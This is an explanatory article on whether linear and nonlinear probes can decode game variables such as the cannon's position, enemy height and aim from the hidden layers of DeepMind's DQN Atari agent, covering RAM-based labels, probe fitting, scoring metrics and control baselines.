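# Decoding player position, enemy height and aim from the hidden layers of game-playing networks

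## The network, the game and the 2015 bet

A neural network that plays a video game takes the screen's pixels as input and outputs an action. In between, it computes thousands of numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, try to translate these numbers into *game variables*, which are quantities in the game's true state that a person would name, such as the player's position, an enemy's height or the aim of a shot.

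In Space Invaders, for example, the player slides a cannon left and right along the bottom of the screen and fires up at rows of enemy ships, which move sideways and down with gradually increasing speed. Orange bunkers stand between the two sides. The cannon's position at any moment is a single horizontal coordinate. Suppose a network plays this game well from the pixels alone. Could someone work out that coordinate from only the numbers inside the network, without ever seeing the screen?

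A commenter on an April 2015 blog post bet that information about the game could be decoded from the hidden layers of the deep Q-network (DQN), which Google DeepMind had presented in *Nature* that February.

### How the deep Q-network turns pixels into actions

DQN is an *agent*, a program that plays a game, and it uses a neural network to make its decisions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described the basic method, in which the network takes raw pixels as input and outputs an estimate of future reward. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) applied one design to 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. On 29 of them, including Space Invaders, DQN reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. Each game had its own trained network. According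 to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained for one game could not play another well.

The Atari console can display only a few moving objects at once, so in some games certain objects appear only in even frames and others only in odd ones. To remove this flicker, Mnih and colleagues took the larger of each pixel's values in the current and previous frames. They then kept only the brightness and shrank the picture from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84. They stacked the four most recent pictures as input because a single picture shows where a bullet is but not which way it is travelling.

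The network is a series of *layers*, each of which is a set of *units*. A unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and adds a constant. In DQN's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, it also replaces any negative result with zero. A unit's output for a given input is its *activation*, and the list of all activations in a layer is that layer's *representation* of the input. *Depth* is the number of hidden layers, which is four in DQN, and *width* is the number of units in a layer.

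Three of the four hidden layers are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and many units apply the same set of weights, called a filter, at different places. The first layer of DQN has 32 filters. Each filter covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels across all four frames and moves 4 pixels at a time (the "stride"). It therefore fits in (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions across and 20 down, so the layer has 20 × 20 × 32 = 12,800 activations. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of the later convolutional layers.

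| Layer | Operation | Shape of the output | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Four stacked grey frames | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 |
| First convolution | 32 filters, 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 12,800 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters, 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 5,184 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters, 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 3,136 |
| Dense layer | Every unit takes in all 3,136 numbers | 512 | 512 |
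| Output | One unit per action | 4 to 18, depending on the game | 4 to 18 |

The dense layer holds about 1.6 million weights, roughly 95% of the total in the hidden layers. Unlike the convolutional layers, it has no grid linking each activation to a region of the screen, and each of its activations may combine information from the whole screen.

Each output unit estimates the *value* of one action. The value of an action is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, for a state s and an action a,

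Q*(s, a) = max over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s, a, π ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the expected value and γ is a discount factor, which Mnih and colleagues set to 0.99. The symbol π stands for a *policy*, a rule that says which action to take in which state. DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, so it makes 15 choices a second. A reward 100 choices away, a little under seven seconds, counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its face value.

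DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value in the network's output, though in the test games it chose an action at random 5% of the time. The value of a state is the value of the best action available in it.

### What the training signal contains

At the start of training the weights are random, and so are the estimates. After each action, the agent stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Each training step draws 32 of these records at random from a memory of the last million frames. The target for each record is the recorded reward plus 0.99 times the highest estimated value in the next state. The training step then adjusts the weights to move the network's estimates towards these targets.

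Suppose the network's estimate for "fire" is 2.0, the shot earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 1.5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, and the update raises the estimate for firing in that situation. The targets come from an older copy of the network, refreshed at intervals, because estimates tend to oscillate or diverge when the latest version sets its own targets. Drawing from memory at random keeps the network from training on runs of neighbouring frames, which are very similar. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely without this random draw. Training on one game took 50 million frames, about 38 days of play.

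The agent trains without labels for game variables such as the cannon's position. The emulator, the program that imitates the console, holds these values in its internal state, but the agent never receives that state. Mnih and colleagues supplied the number of available actions but not what each button does. During training, they cut every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so an enemy worth many points and an enemy worth few produce the same signal. They also supplied the number of lives left, which marked where an episode ended.

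If the cannon's coordinate is present in the hidden layers, either training built it up because it helped to predict reward, or it passed through from the pixels because nothing removed it.

There is some reason to expect game-playing networks to compute position information that helps them play. Mnih and colleagues plotted DQN's action values during a rally in Pong, the table-tennis game. While the ball was still far from the agent's paddle, every action had a value of about 0.7. As the ball approached, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have meant missing the ball. A network could hardly produce these values without computing something that depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle. But it might compute only the gap between them, without representing either position separately.

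### The map of Space Invaders states

Mnih and colleagues examined the Space Invaders network by letting the agent play for two hours of game time and recording the dense layer's 512 activations for every state. They then ran t-SNE, an algorithm that plots each state as a point on a plane and tends to place states with similar activations near each other. They coloured each point by the value DQN assigned to the state, from dark blue (lowest) to dark red (highest).

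Screens full of enemies and screens with almost none left had high values, while half-cleared screens had lower ones. The proposed explanation is that clearing a screen brings on a fresh one full of targets, so a nearly empty screen is soon followed by more reward. Screens that look alike mostly landed near each other, but some that look different also landed close together because their expected rewards were similar. In one such group, the screens differed in their orange bunkers, which matter little near the end of a level.

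Part of this order follows from the architecture. The output layer only takes weighted sums of the 512 activations, so two screens with nearly the same representation must have nearly the same values. But two screens with equal values can have very different representations. The architecture alone therefore doesn't force dissimilar screens of similar value to sit close together, which makes it informative that they did.

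The bunkers suggest that the last hidden layer can represent something plainly visible on the screen only weakly when it has little bearing on reward, which is a mild warning for anyone hoping to decode game variables. Points that lie close together can still differ, however, and a small difference may be enough for a decoder. The colours do not show whether the cannon's coordinate or the height of the enemies can be decoded, because Mnih and colleagues coloured the points only by value.

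A second map added 30 minutes of human play to the agent's two hours. Points from human play and agent play formed similar, overlapping structures, so the representations carried over to states from human play, at least within the same game.

### A post about alien concepts, and a wager in the comments

The map soon appeared in Kaj Sotala's *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), which asks what happens to an agent's values when its concepts change. His examples include landowners who have to rethink what they own once aeroplanes exist, and an AI that has learned to stay in a box and then learns a physics in which location is not fundamental. Sotala starts from the idea that concepts are tools for obtaining reward. If several different situations are each one action away from the same rewarding situation, a learner has reason to group them under one concept.

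Sotala used DQN's map as an illustration, reading it as a primitive space of concepts in which the relations between game states depend on their value and on how easily one state leads to another. He also wrote that states which look alike but differ in value lie apart. This goes somewhat further than the DQN paper, which mostly describes look-alike states as tending to lie close together. The map supports the weaker claim that value helps organise the representation.

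One reader of the post doubted that the agent had any concept a person would recognise, such as a ship, a shield, a bullet, a space invader or a group of invaders. The reader argued that human players would adapt quickly if the ship fired downwards from the top of the screen, and wondered what the agent would predict if shown a film of the ship flying up into the invaders. DQN has no internal simulator in the usual sense of the term, although one reply claimed that it does. Mnih and colleagues describe their algorithm as model-free, meaning that it learns values from experience without explicitly estimating how the game will unfold.

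Another commenter agreed that DQN's concepts must be alien, arguing that the game is really a set of coordinates and movement patterns, and that the picture is only a rendering that lets humans apply familiar categories. The commenter therefore bet that one could translate DQN's representations into the player's coordinate, the enemies' height and some equivalent of where a shot is aimed, if the neural network has enough depth and width.

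The reasoning has a gap, because DQN receives only the rendered image, never the coordinates. The network has to compute any coordinates its layers contain from the same picture a human player sees. This makes the bet more interesting, because success would mean that training on reward had preserved or rebuilt quantities the designers never supplied.

### What the bet claims

The bet was informal, and the commenter specified no stake, method of translation or margin of error. The bet can still be broken into claims that an experiment could disprove.

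The central claim is that the variables are *decodable*, meaning that a specified kind of decoder, tested on frames it was not trained on, can predict them from a representation. The kind of decoder matters because the pixels already contain the cannon's coordinate, so a powerful enough decoder could recover it from almost any early layer. Experimenters therefore use a small model, called a probe.

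The three variables in the bet also differ in how easy they are to define and to read off the screen. The player's coordinate is a single number describing one visible object. Enemy height could mean the height of the lowest ship, the top row or the average of the formation. Aim, meaning whether a shot will hit, is not drawn on the screen. It depends on the cannon's position, the enemies' movement and the time the shot needs to reach them, so a probe could succeed on the coordinate and fail on the aim.

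The condition at the end of the bet includes two more claims, that depth matters and that width matters. As the commenter phrased it, the condition protects the bet from almost any failure, because the loser could always answer that the network was too small. DQN has four hidden layers, with 512 units in the last, and the bet doesn't specify whether that is enough. The two claims can be tested separately. If depth helps, a variable should be easier to decode from later layers, or from networks with more layers. If width helps, adding units to a layer without changing the number of layers should improve decoding. Either prediction could fail. More units give a probe more numbers to work with, but each added layer could also lose information that doesn't bear on reward, as may have happened with the bunkers.

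The bet does not address whether the network uses the information a probe can decode. A coordinate could be perfectly decodable from the dense layer without influencing which action the agent chooses. A probe's accuracy would be the same whether or not the network used the coordinate, so an experimenter has to change the activations and check whether the agent's choice of action changes.

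## Where the true values of game variables come from

To test whether the cannon's coordinate can be decoded, a researcher needs its true value, called a *label*, on thousands of frames. Researchers who work with photographs often have to pay people to label each picture by hand. A game program has to keep track of its objects to draw the next frame, so anyone who can read the program's state can label every frame at almost no cost. The main difficulty is working out which part of the state corresponds to which game variable.

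### Reading the Atari's 128 bytes

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory (RAM), and each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers can read this memory through an emulator. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the emulator lists the 128 numbers as one type of observation, along with the 210-by-160-pixel screen image. The numbers are unlabeled, and each game's programmers decided what to store where.

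Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, worked out what many of these bytes mean in 22 games and published the result as the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI). They relied on commented disassemblies, which are translations of a game cartridge's machine code back into readable instructions, with notes by hobbyists on what the instructions do. If one instruction increases a byte when the player pushes the joystick right, and another uses the same byte to place the player's character on the screen, the byte very probably holds the character's horizontal position.

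In the hobbyist forum thread *ram bits info for atari 2600 games* (March 2019), a user called ankesh, apparently Anand, asked whether anyone had a list that matched memory locations to their meanings. One member replied with part of his own annotated list for the game Warlords, in which one byte holds the ball's horizontal position and another holds the first player's vertical position, from 84 at the top to 60 at the bottom. In a third byte, one of the eight bits records whether the ball is moving up or down, and another records whether it is moving left or right. The member had not yet deciphered the last four. AtariAge's *Definitive Combat Disassembly* likewise describes a byte whose separate bits switch different features of the game on or off.

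AtariARI reads the relevant bytes after every action and returns them under readable names. The sample frame of Ms. Pac-Man that Anand and colleagues published with their code has 17 labels. The player is at 88 across and 98 down, and the ghost Blinky is at 88 across and 50 down. Other labels give the number of dots eaten and the direction the player is facing.

The benchmark has 308 labels in five categories. The table shows how many of them belong to Pong and Space Invaders.

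| Category | What it covers | Pong | Space Invaders | All 22 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | Coordinates of whatever the player controls | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| Small-object position | Coordinates of balls, missiles and the like | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| Other positions | Coordinates of enemies and other objects | 1 | 2 | 124 |
| Score, clock, lives and display | Counters, including gauges such as an oxygen meter | 2 | 2 | 49 |
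| Miscellaneous | Facts particular to one game | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 308 |

The category totals add up to 309 because the published entry for Asteroids lists a total of 41, although its counts add up to 42. Breakout alone accounts for 31 of the 70 miscellaneous labels, which include whether each block in its wall still exists.

Pong's six labels fit the game closely, with one for each paddle, which moves only up and down, two for the ball's position, and one for each side's score. The seven Space Invaders labels leave more out. The two labels for other positions are too few to locate every enemy ship separately, though they would be enough for a formation that moves as a block. The single small-object label gives only one of a missile's two coordinates, so the labels do not fully locate a shot in flight. Of the three variables in the 2015 bet, the benchmark therefore supplies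 the player's coordinate directly and, at most, a starting point for the other two.

### Objects from memory, from the screen or from the game engine

A list of named bytes does not record how large an object is or where it was a moment ago. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues extended AtariARI's approach from single numbers to whole objects. Their software returns a list of the objects on the screen, each with a position and size. It can build this list either by applying handwritten rules to the picture or by calculating the objects from the bytes in memory. To find the right bytes, they wrote scripts that, among other things, search for correlations within the memory. By May 2024 they listed 45 games, including Space Invaders. Four of these were still in progress, and two worked only from the picture.

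A researcher can check the labels by running both methods and inspecting the frames on which they disagree, since a misread byte and a faulty rule for finding coloured shapes are unlikely to produce the same wrong position.

Developers can avoid the deciphering by rewriting the game. JAXAtari's *Pong Environment* documents a rewritten Pong whose state consists of named variables, including the positions and speeds of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. A function draws each frame from this state, so the labels are exactly the numbers used to draw the frame. But a rewritten game may differ from the original in small ways, which matters to anyone studying a network trained on the original.

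Researchers can also read true values from three-dimensional games. VizDoom, a research platform built on the first-person shooter Doom, can export variables such as the player's health, ammunition, position and heading at each step. The exported position is a location on the game's map, but the picture shows only the player's view, so a network would have to infer the position from walls and landmarks. In the Atari game Space Invaders, by contrast, the cannon's coordinate matches where it appears on the screen.

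### Variables the researcher has to compute

Many quantities that a person would name are not stored in memory, so the researcher has to compute them from quantities that are. The values of these *derived variables* depend on the definitions the researcher chooses.

To measure horizontal speed, OCAtari's RAM extraction mode subtracts an object's previous position from its current one. DQN acts on every fourth frame, so an object moving steadily travels four times as far between two of its choices as between two consecutive frames. The subtraction also gives a falsely high speed when a ball leaves the screen and reappears in the centre. Anand and colleagues gave their networks one frame at a time, so a failure to decode speed from them would show little about what DQN, with its four stacked frames, could represent.

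For distance, OCAtari uses the Manhattan distance between the centres of two objects, which is the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap, both without their signs:

distance = |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|

The straight-line distance would be just as reasonable, but the choice affects what a probe can find. Suppose each coordinate of the two objects can be computed as a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The signed gap x₁ − x₂ can then be computed the same way, because subtraction is a weighted sum. Removing the sign can't be done with a weighted sum, so a probe limited to weighted sums may decode the signed gap perfectly and the distance badly, although both come from the same information.

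For enemy height in Space Invaders, researchers also have to decide which height to use as the label. OCAtari notes that the game uses single bits to record which objects to display. Suppose one byte gives the height of the whole formation and the rows are 16 pixels apart. When the player destroys the last ship in the bottom row, the height of the lowest surviving ship jumps by 16 pixels while the byte stays the same. Using the byte as the label therefore tests for the position of the formation. To test for the height of the lowest surviving ship, the researcher has to combine the byte with the display bits.

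Aim involves the most decisions. Say a shot rises at 4 pixels per frame towards an enemy 120 pixels above the cannon, so that it arrives after 120/4 = 30 frames. If the enemy moves right at half a pixel per frame, it will have travelled 15 pixels by then, and the cannon has to fire from 15 pixels to the right of the enemy's present position. In general, with c for the cannon's horizontal position, e for the enemy's, v for the enemy's horizontal speed, h for the height between them and u for the speed of the shot,

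miss distance = c − (e + v × h/u)

"Aim" could mean this miss distance, the simpler gap c − e, or a yes-or-no label for whether the shot will hit. The formula assumes that no bunker is in the way and that the enemy doesn't turn at the edge of the screen or drop a row while the shot is in the air. The researcher also has to decide which enemy counts as the target. Instead of using the formula, the researcher can save the emulator's state, fire, let the game run and record whether the shot hit something. This gives a reliable yes-or-no label for one continuation of the game, but it doesn't measure how far the shot missed by.

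These definitions differ in how much a network would have to compute. The gap c − e requires only two positions, while the miss distance also requires a speed and a travel time. A claim that aim is decodable therefore means little until the researcher says which definition the probe was trained on.

### How labels go wrong

Memory coordinates do not always match screen coordinates. The University of Stuttgart's *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge* contains AtariARI labels for a frame of that game in which the player's vertical position is 235, although the picture is only 210 pixels high. In Warlords, according to the annotated list, the numbers increase towards the top of the screen, whereas image coordinates usually increase towards the bottom.

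A fixed shift or reversed direction in a single coordinate is mostly harmless, since a probe that adds a constant to a weighted sum can correct for it. Errors in derived variables can be harder to correct. Suppose the cannon's stored position is 5 pixels too far to the right and the enemy's is exact. The signed gap between them is then off by 5 on every frame, which a constant can correct. But the unsigned distance is 5 too large when the cannon is to the right of the enemy and 5 too small when it is well to the left, so no single constant can correct it.

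Resizing the frames causes a related problem. Anand and colleagues warn that their labels are meant for full-size frames and that results will be inaccurate on shrunken ones. Each pixel of DQN's shrunken input covers about 1.9 original pixels across and 2.5 down, so a label accurate to one original pixel may require more detail than the network received. A fair test of DQN would have to allow for this.

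Some positions are missing from memory. The console's video chip tracks horizontal positions with its own internal counters, and a game can tell it to move an object left or right. According to one of the replies to ankesh, Combat sets its tanks at known places when a game starts and never stores their horizontal positions afterwards. Bytes can also change their meaning during play. Davie and other forum members (2020), in *What does the 128byte RAM contains when the game is running?*, explain that programmers reuse scarce memory, so a byte that described one type of enemy may describe something different once another type replaces it. The processor also uses the same 128 bytes to temporarily store where to resume after a subroutine. A label taken from a reused byte would be right in some frames and meaningless in others.

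Even named variables can be wrong. In the PyGame Learning Environment's Pong clone, the two fields named for the ball's velocity contain its position instead (*Source code for ple.games.pong*). A researcher who trusted the names could report that a network represents velocity when the probe had only decoded position. In the sample Ms. Pac-Man frame, the emulator's count is three lives but the label taken from memory is two, perhaps because only one count includes the life in play. A probe's score would not reveal either problem, so researchers need to check labels against the picture before training a probe on them.

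### Which frames the labels describe

Correct labels can still make a poor test if a variable hardly changes. When a counter is at zero in 90% of frames, a probe that always predicts zero is right 90% of the time without using the network at all. Anand and colleagues therefore dropped every variable whose *entropy* was below 0.6. Entropy measures how spread out a variable's values are:

H = −Σ p log p

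where p is the share of frames with a given value and the sum runs over all values. A variable that splits 90 to 10 between two values has an entropy of 0.47 with logarithms to base 2, or 0.33 with natural logarithms, and fails the threshold either way. An even split gives 1 or 0.69 and passes. The filter has a cost, however. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, who reused the benchmark on 20 games, point out that it removes large objects with low entropy from the labels. A benchmark average therefore says nothing about how well a network represents things that rarely change.

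Near-duplicate frames can inflate a probe's score too. If a researcher shuffles all the frames before splitting them into training and test sets, most test frames will have a nearly identical frame in the training set, so a probe can do well by memorising. The benchmark's code collects separate episodes for training and testing, and Anand and colleagues made sure that no frame appeared in both sets. This check is sensible but incomplete, because two frames that differ only in a digit of the game score still count as different.

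Finally, the labels depend on which agent was playing. Anand and colleagues collected one set of frames from an agent that pressed buttons at random and another from agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. They made the trained agents act at random 20% of the time for variety. These agents scored zero on average in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture. The two sets clearly differ in Space Invaders, where always guessing the most common value gave an F1 score (a classification measure from 0 to 1) of 0.14 on random play and 0.02 on trained play.

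The player's skill can change which variables pass the entropy filter. The trained Pong agent averaged 21 points, the largest possible winning margin, and an agent that wins every match 21–0 keeps its opponent's score at zero, so that variable has no entropy. Skill can also make variables correlate. A good Pong player keeps the paddle roughly level with the approaching ball, so a probe could predict the paddle's height fairly well from a network that represents only the ball. Random play largely removes this correlation, but a random player rarely clears a screen in Space Invaders and so produces few of the nearly empty screens to which DQN assigned high values. Studying what DQN represents during its own games requires frames from those games, but adding some frames from random play may help separate variables that are correlated in skilled play.

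## Training and scoring a probe

Once every frame has a label, a researcher can test whether a layer's activations predict it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes.
2. At each frame, save the activations of the chosen layer together with the label.
3. Divide the episodes into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the frames of an episode in the same set.
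4. Fit the probe on the training set with the network frozen, and use the validation set for choices such as which layer to probe.
5. Score the finished probe on the test set.

When the network is frozen, training changes only the probe's weights. If it also changed the network's weights, the score would describe a new network trained to predict the variable.

Splitting the data by episode keeps near-identical neighbouring frames in the same set. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer small machines whose internal state was hidden from them, then fitted probes on 70% of the recorded episodes and tested them on the other 30%. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and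 tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate collection of levels, so a probe could not succeed by memorising a level's layout.

If a researcher probes ten layers and reports the best test score, that score will tend to be too high, because the layer was picked partly by luck. Choosing the layer on a validation set prevents this. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of language models that decide whether to intervene, avoids the problem by choosing the layer within the training data.

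### A linear probe, worked by hand

For a numerical variable such as the cannon's position, the usual linear probe is *ridge regression*. Its prediction is ẑ = Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, W holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the W and b that minimise

Σ (z − Wh − b)² + λ‖W‖²

where z is the label, the sum runs over the training frames and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The number λ, chosen on the validation set, sets how heavily large weights count against the fit. The penalty matters because many of the 512 activations in DQN's dense layer may rise and fall together. Without it, the fit can give two such activations huge weights of opposite sign that match accidents of the training frames and fail on new ones.

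This example uses a two-unit layer, four training frames and three test frames from another episode. The last column gives the predictions of a probe fitted with λ = 0.

| Frame | h₁ | h₂ | True position | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 39 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 | 60 | 61 |
| Training 3 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 51 |
| Training 4 | 2 | 2 | 74 | 73 |
| Test 1 | 1 | 1 | 58 | 56 |
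| Test 2 | 3 | 0 | 68 | 72 |
| Test 3 | 0 | 1 | 48 | 45 |

In the training frames, both activations average 1 and the position averages 56. The two activations are uncorrelated, so each weight can be worked out separately. For h₁, multiply each frame's deviation from the average activation by its position and add up: −40 + 60 − 50 + 74 = 44. Dividing by the sum of the squared deviations, which is 4, gives a weight of 11. The same steps for h₂ give 24/4 = 6. The constant is 56 − 11 − 6 = 39, so the fitted probe is

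position = 11h₁ + 6h₂ + 39

The standard score for such a probe is R², the share of the variable's variation that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ (z − ẑ)² / Σ (z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the mean label and both sums run over the test frames. The test errors are 2, 4 and 3 pixels, and their squares add up to 29. The true test positions have a mean of 58, and their squared deviations from it add up to 200. R² is therefore 1 − 29/200 = 0.855. On the training frames it is 0.994, which shows why only the test score counts.

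Setting λ = 4 raises each divisor from 4 to 4 + 4 = 8, which halves the weights to 5.5 and 3 and raises the constant to 47.5. R² drops to 0.745 on the training frames but rises slightly to 0.869 on the test frames.

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the mean. The score can also be negative. A probe that predicted 68, 48 and 58 for the three test frames would have an R² of −2.

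R² also depends on how much the variable varies. If the cannon had moved over a wider range and the squared deviations had added up to 2,000, the same errors of 2, 4 and 3 pixels would have given an R² of 0.986. Two games can therefore have different R² values even when their probes are equally accurate in pixels.

### Classifiers and F1

Some variables are categories, such as the direction a character is facing. For these a linear probe computes one weighted sum per category and turns the sums into probabilities:

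p(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

The prediction is the category k with the highest probability. Anand and colleagues used this form even for coordinates. A byte of Atari memory can take 256 values, so they trained a separate 256-way classifier as the probe for each labelled byte. Each probe takes a representation of 256 numbers as input and therefore has 256 × 256 weights and 256 constants, a total of 65,792 parameters. They fitted the probes on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 for validation and tested on 10,000.

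They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines two rates. For one category, *precision* is the share of the probe's predictions of that category that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the category's true cases that the probe finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Plain accuracy can mislead when one category dominates. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues classified each square by the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a fifth category. Suppose "never" is right for 90 squares out of 100. A probe that always answers "never" is 90% accurate. Its F1 for "never" is 0.95, but it is 0 for each of the four directions, so the average over the five categories is 0.19. Bush and colleagues reported this average, *macro F1*, for that reason. Allchin instead rescaled accuracy to the share of the possible improvement over the most common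 answer:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

If the most common answer is right 90% of the time, a probe with 95% accuracy has a recovery of 0.5.

The same representation can score high on R² and low on F1. Suppose a layer encodes the cannon's position to within 2 pixels, with errors of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally common, while the cannon moves evenly over a range of 100 pixels. R² is then about 0.998. A 256-way classifier on the same layer would predict the exact position only about one time in five, and F1 counts a one-pixel error the same as a fifty-pixel error. A low F1 for a coordinate in the Atari benchmark therefore doesn't show that the network fails to represent the object's approximate position.

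### What a score means

A feedforward network such as DQN computes each hidden layer entirely from its input. The layer therefore can't contain more information about the game than the stacked frames do. In the notation of information theory,

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x)

where x is the input and I, the *mutual information*, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An agent with memory can also retain information from earlier inputs, but nothing beyond what it has received. *Before the Choice* (2026) applies the same point to language models: the aim of probing is to find out how a model organises information that is already in its input.

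A probe's score measures how *accessible* a variable is, meaning how easily a given kind of probe can extract it. Computation inside a network can make a variable more accessible even though it adds no information.

A linear probe may be able to read the cannon's horizontal position directly from the raw screen, without any computation by the network. If the cannon always has the same shape and is the only bright object in the bottom rows, its position is a weighted sum of the pixel brightnesses in those rows. Each pixel's weight is its column number divided by the cannon's total brightness, which never changes. A perfect score on a hidden layer would then show only that the layer still contained the position.

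A linear probe on the pixels cannot exactly recover the height of the lowest surviving enemy. If two ships remain in the bottom row, destroying one leaves this height unchanged, while destroying the second raises it by a whole row. But removing a given ship always changes a weighted sum of pixels by the same amount, whether or not the other ship is still there. If a linear probe on a hidden layer can recover the height exactly, the network's layers have done some of the nonlinear computation it requires.

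Low scores also need careful interpretation. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions that leaked into a model's training data, treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that the model lacks the variable, because the variable may be encoded nonlinearly or at another layer.

A high score also does not show that the network uses the variable. Establishing that takes interventions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of early probing work on language models, describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy. They trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

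### How strong should the probe be?

A linear probe misses variables that a layer represents in a more tangled form. The usual stronger alternative is a small neural network with one hidden layer of its own:

ẑ = W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂

A probe with two hidden units can compute the unsigned distance between two objects exactly. If d is the signed gap between them, the distance is max(0, d) + max(0, −d), where max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero. A weighted sum of the objects' positions cannot produce this distance.

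But in that case the probe, not the game-playing network, has removed the sign. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

Supporters of strong probes reply that this objection confuses two aims. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most powerful probe available to measure how much information a representation contains, since a weaker one gives a worse estimate. Their argument is sound for that aim, but with a feedforward game-playing network, researchers already know much of the answer because the screen shows where the visible objects are. They still don't know what form the network has put the information into, and a limited probe is better for finding that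 out.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) add an architectural argument for linear probes in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They probed language models playing games such as a version of poker for facts the models had to infer, such as an opponent's card. Apart from a rescaling step, each component that takes in a model's hidden state begins with a weighted sum of it, so its first operation can extract whatever a linear probe can. The argument fits DQN's dense layer especially well, because the output layer only takes weighted sums of the dense layer's 512 activations. It is weaker for earlier layers, where a variable in nonlinear form could still affect the action after later layers convert it to linear form.

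Researchers can fit both linear and nonlinear probes and compare them. Sobotka and colleagues found that linear probes became less accurate as the inference required of the model became more complicated. A probe with two hidden layers lost accuracy in the same way, so the restriction to linear probes did not fully explain the decline. By contrast, when Hewitt and Liang probed a language model for grammatical links between words, a probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate and a simpler one 89.0%. They concluded that some of the information about sentence structure was not available to the simpler probe.

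Another approach, proposed in Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), scores a probe by how much data it needs. It measures the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender divides the labels into blocks and sends the first without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They repeat this for each remaining block, retraining on everything sent so far. If the variable is easy to extract, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the whole message is short. If the probe needs a lot of data to succeed, the early blocks compress poorly and the message is longer. Sobotka and colleagues used this method to probe for which of two types an opponent belonged to. At the best layer of the language model Llama 3.1 70B,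 the message was 1.85 times shorter than without compression, or about 0.54 bits per label instead of 1.

### Controls

No score means much without something to compare it with. The main comparisons are these:

| Control | What the researcher does | What a high control score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | Always predicts the most common value | The variable hardly changes |
| Raw pixels | Trains the same probe on the screen image | The variable was already accessible in the input |
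| Observable features | Trains the same probe on quantities the agent can observe directly | The probe could work the variable out from those quantities |
| Untrained network | Trains the same probe on a network of the same shape with random weights | The architecture makes the variable accessible without any learning |
| Shuffled labels | Pairs activations with labels from other frames or episodes | Data has leaked between the sets, or the labels follow a pattern unrelated to the activations' content |
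| Control task | Gives each type of input its own fixed, random label | The probe can memorise arbitrary answers |
| Supervised network | Trains a network of the same shape directly on the labels | The architecture is able to represent the variable |

The supervised network provides a ceiling. On the Atari benchmark's frames from random play, the average F1 over the 22 games was 0.14 for the majority guess, 0.44 for an untrained network and 0.82 for a supervised one. A trained network that scored 0.50 would beat the untrained network by only 0.06, so learning would not be needed to explain most of its score, even though it would be well above the majority guess. Untrained networks can do this well partly because a wide layer of random combinations preserves much of the picture. Allchin used supervised training to distinguish agents that could not represent a hidden state from agents that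 could but did not learn to.

A raw-input control is fair only if it covers the same region as the main probe. Bush and colleagues trained their smallest probe, which had 160 weights, on the 32 activations at one square of the Sokoban board, and trained its control on the raw description of that square alone. They also compared probes that covered three-by-three blocks of squares. The larger region helped the raw-input probe much more than the activation probe, so a control limited to one square would have understated how much a probe can decode from the raw board.

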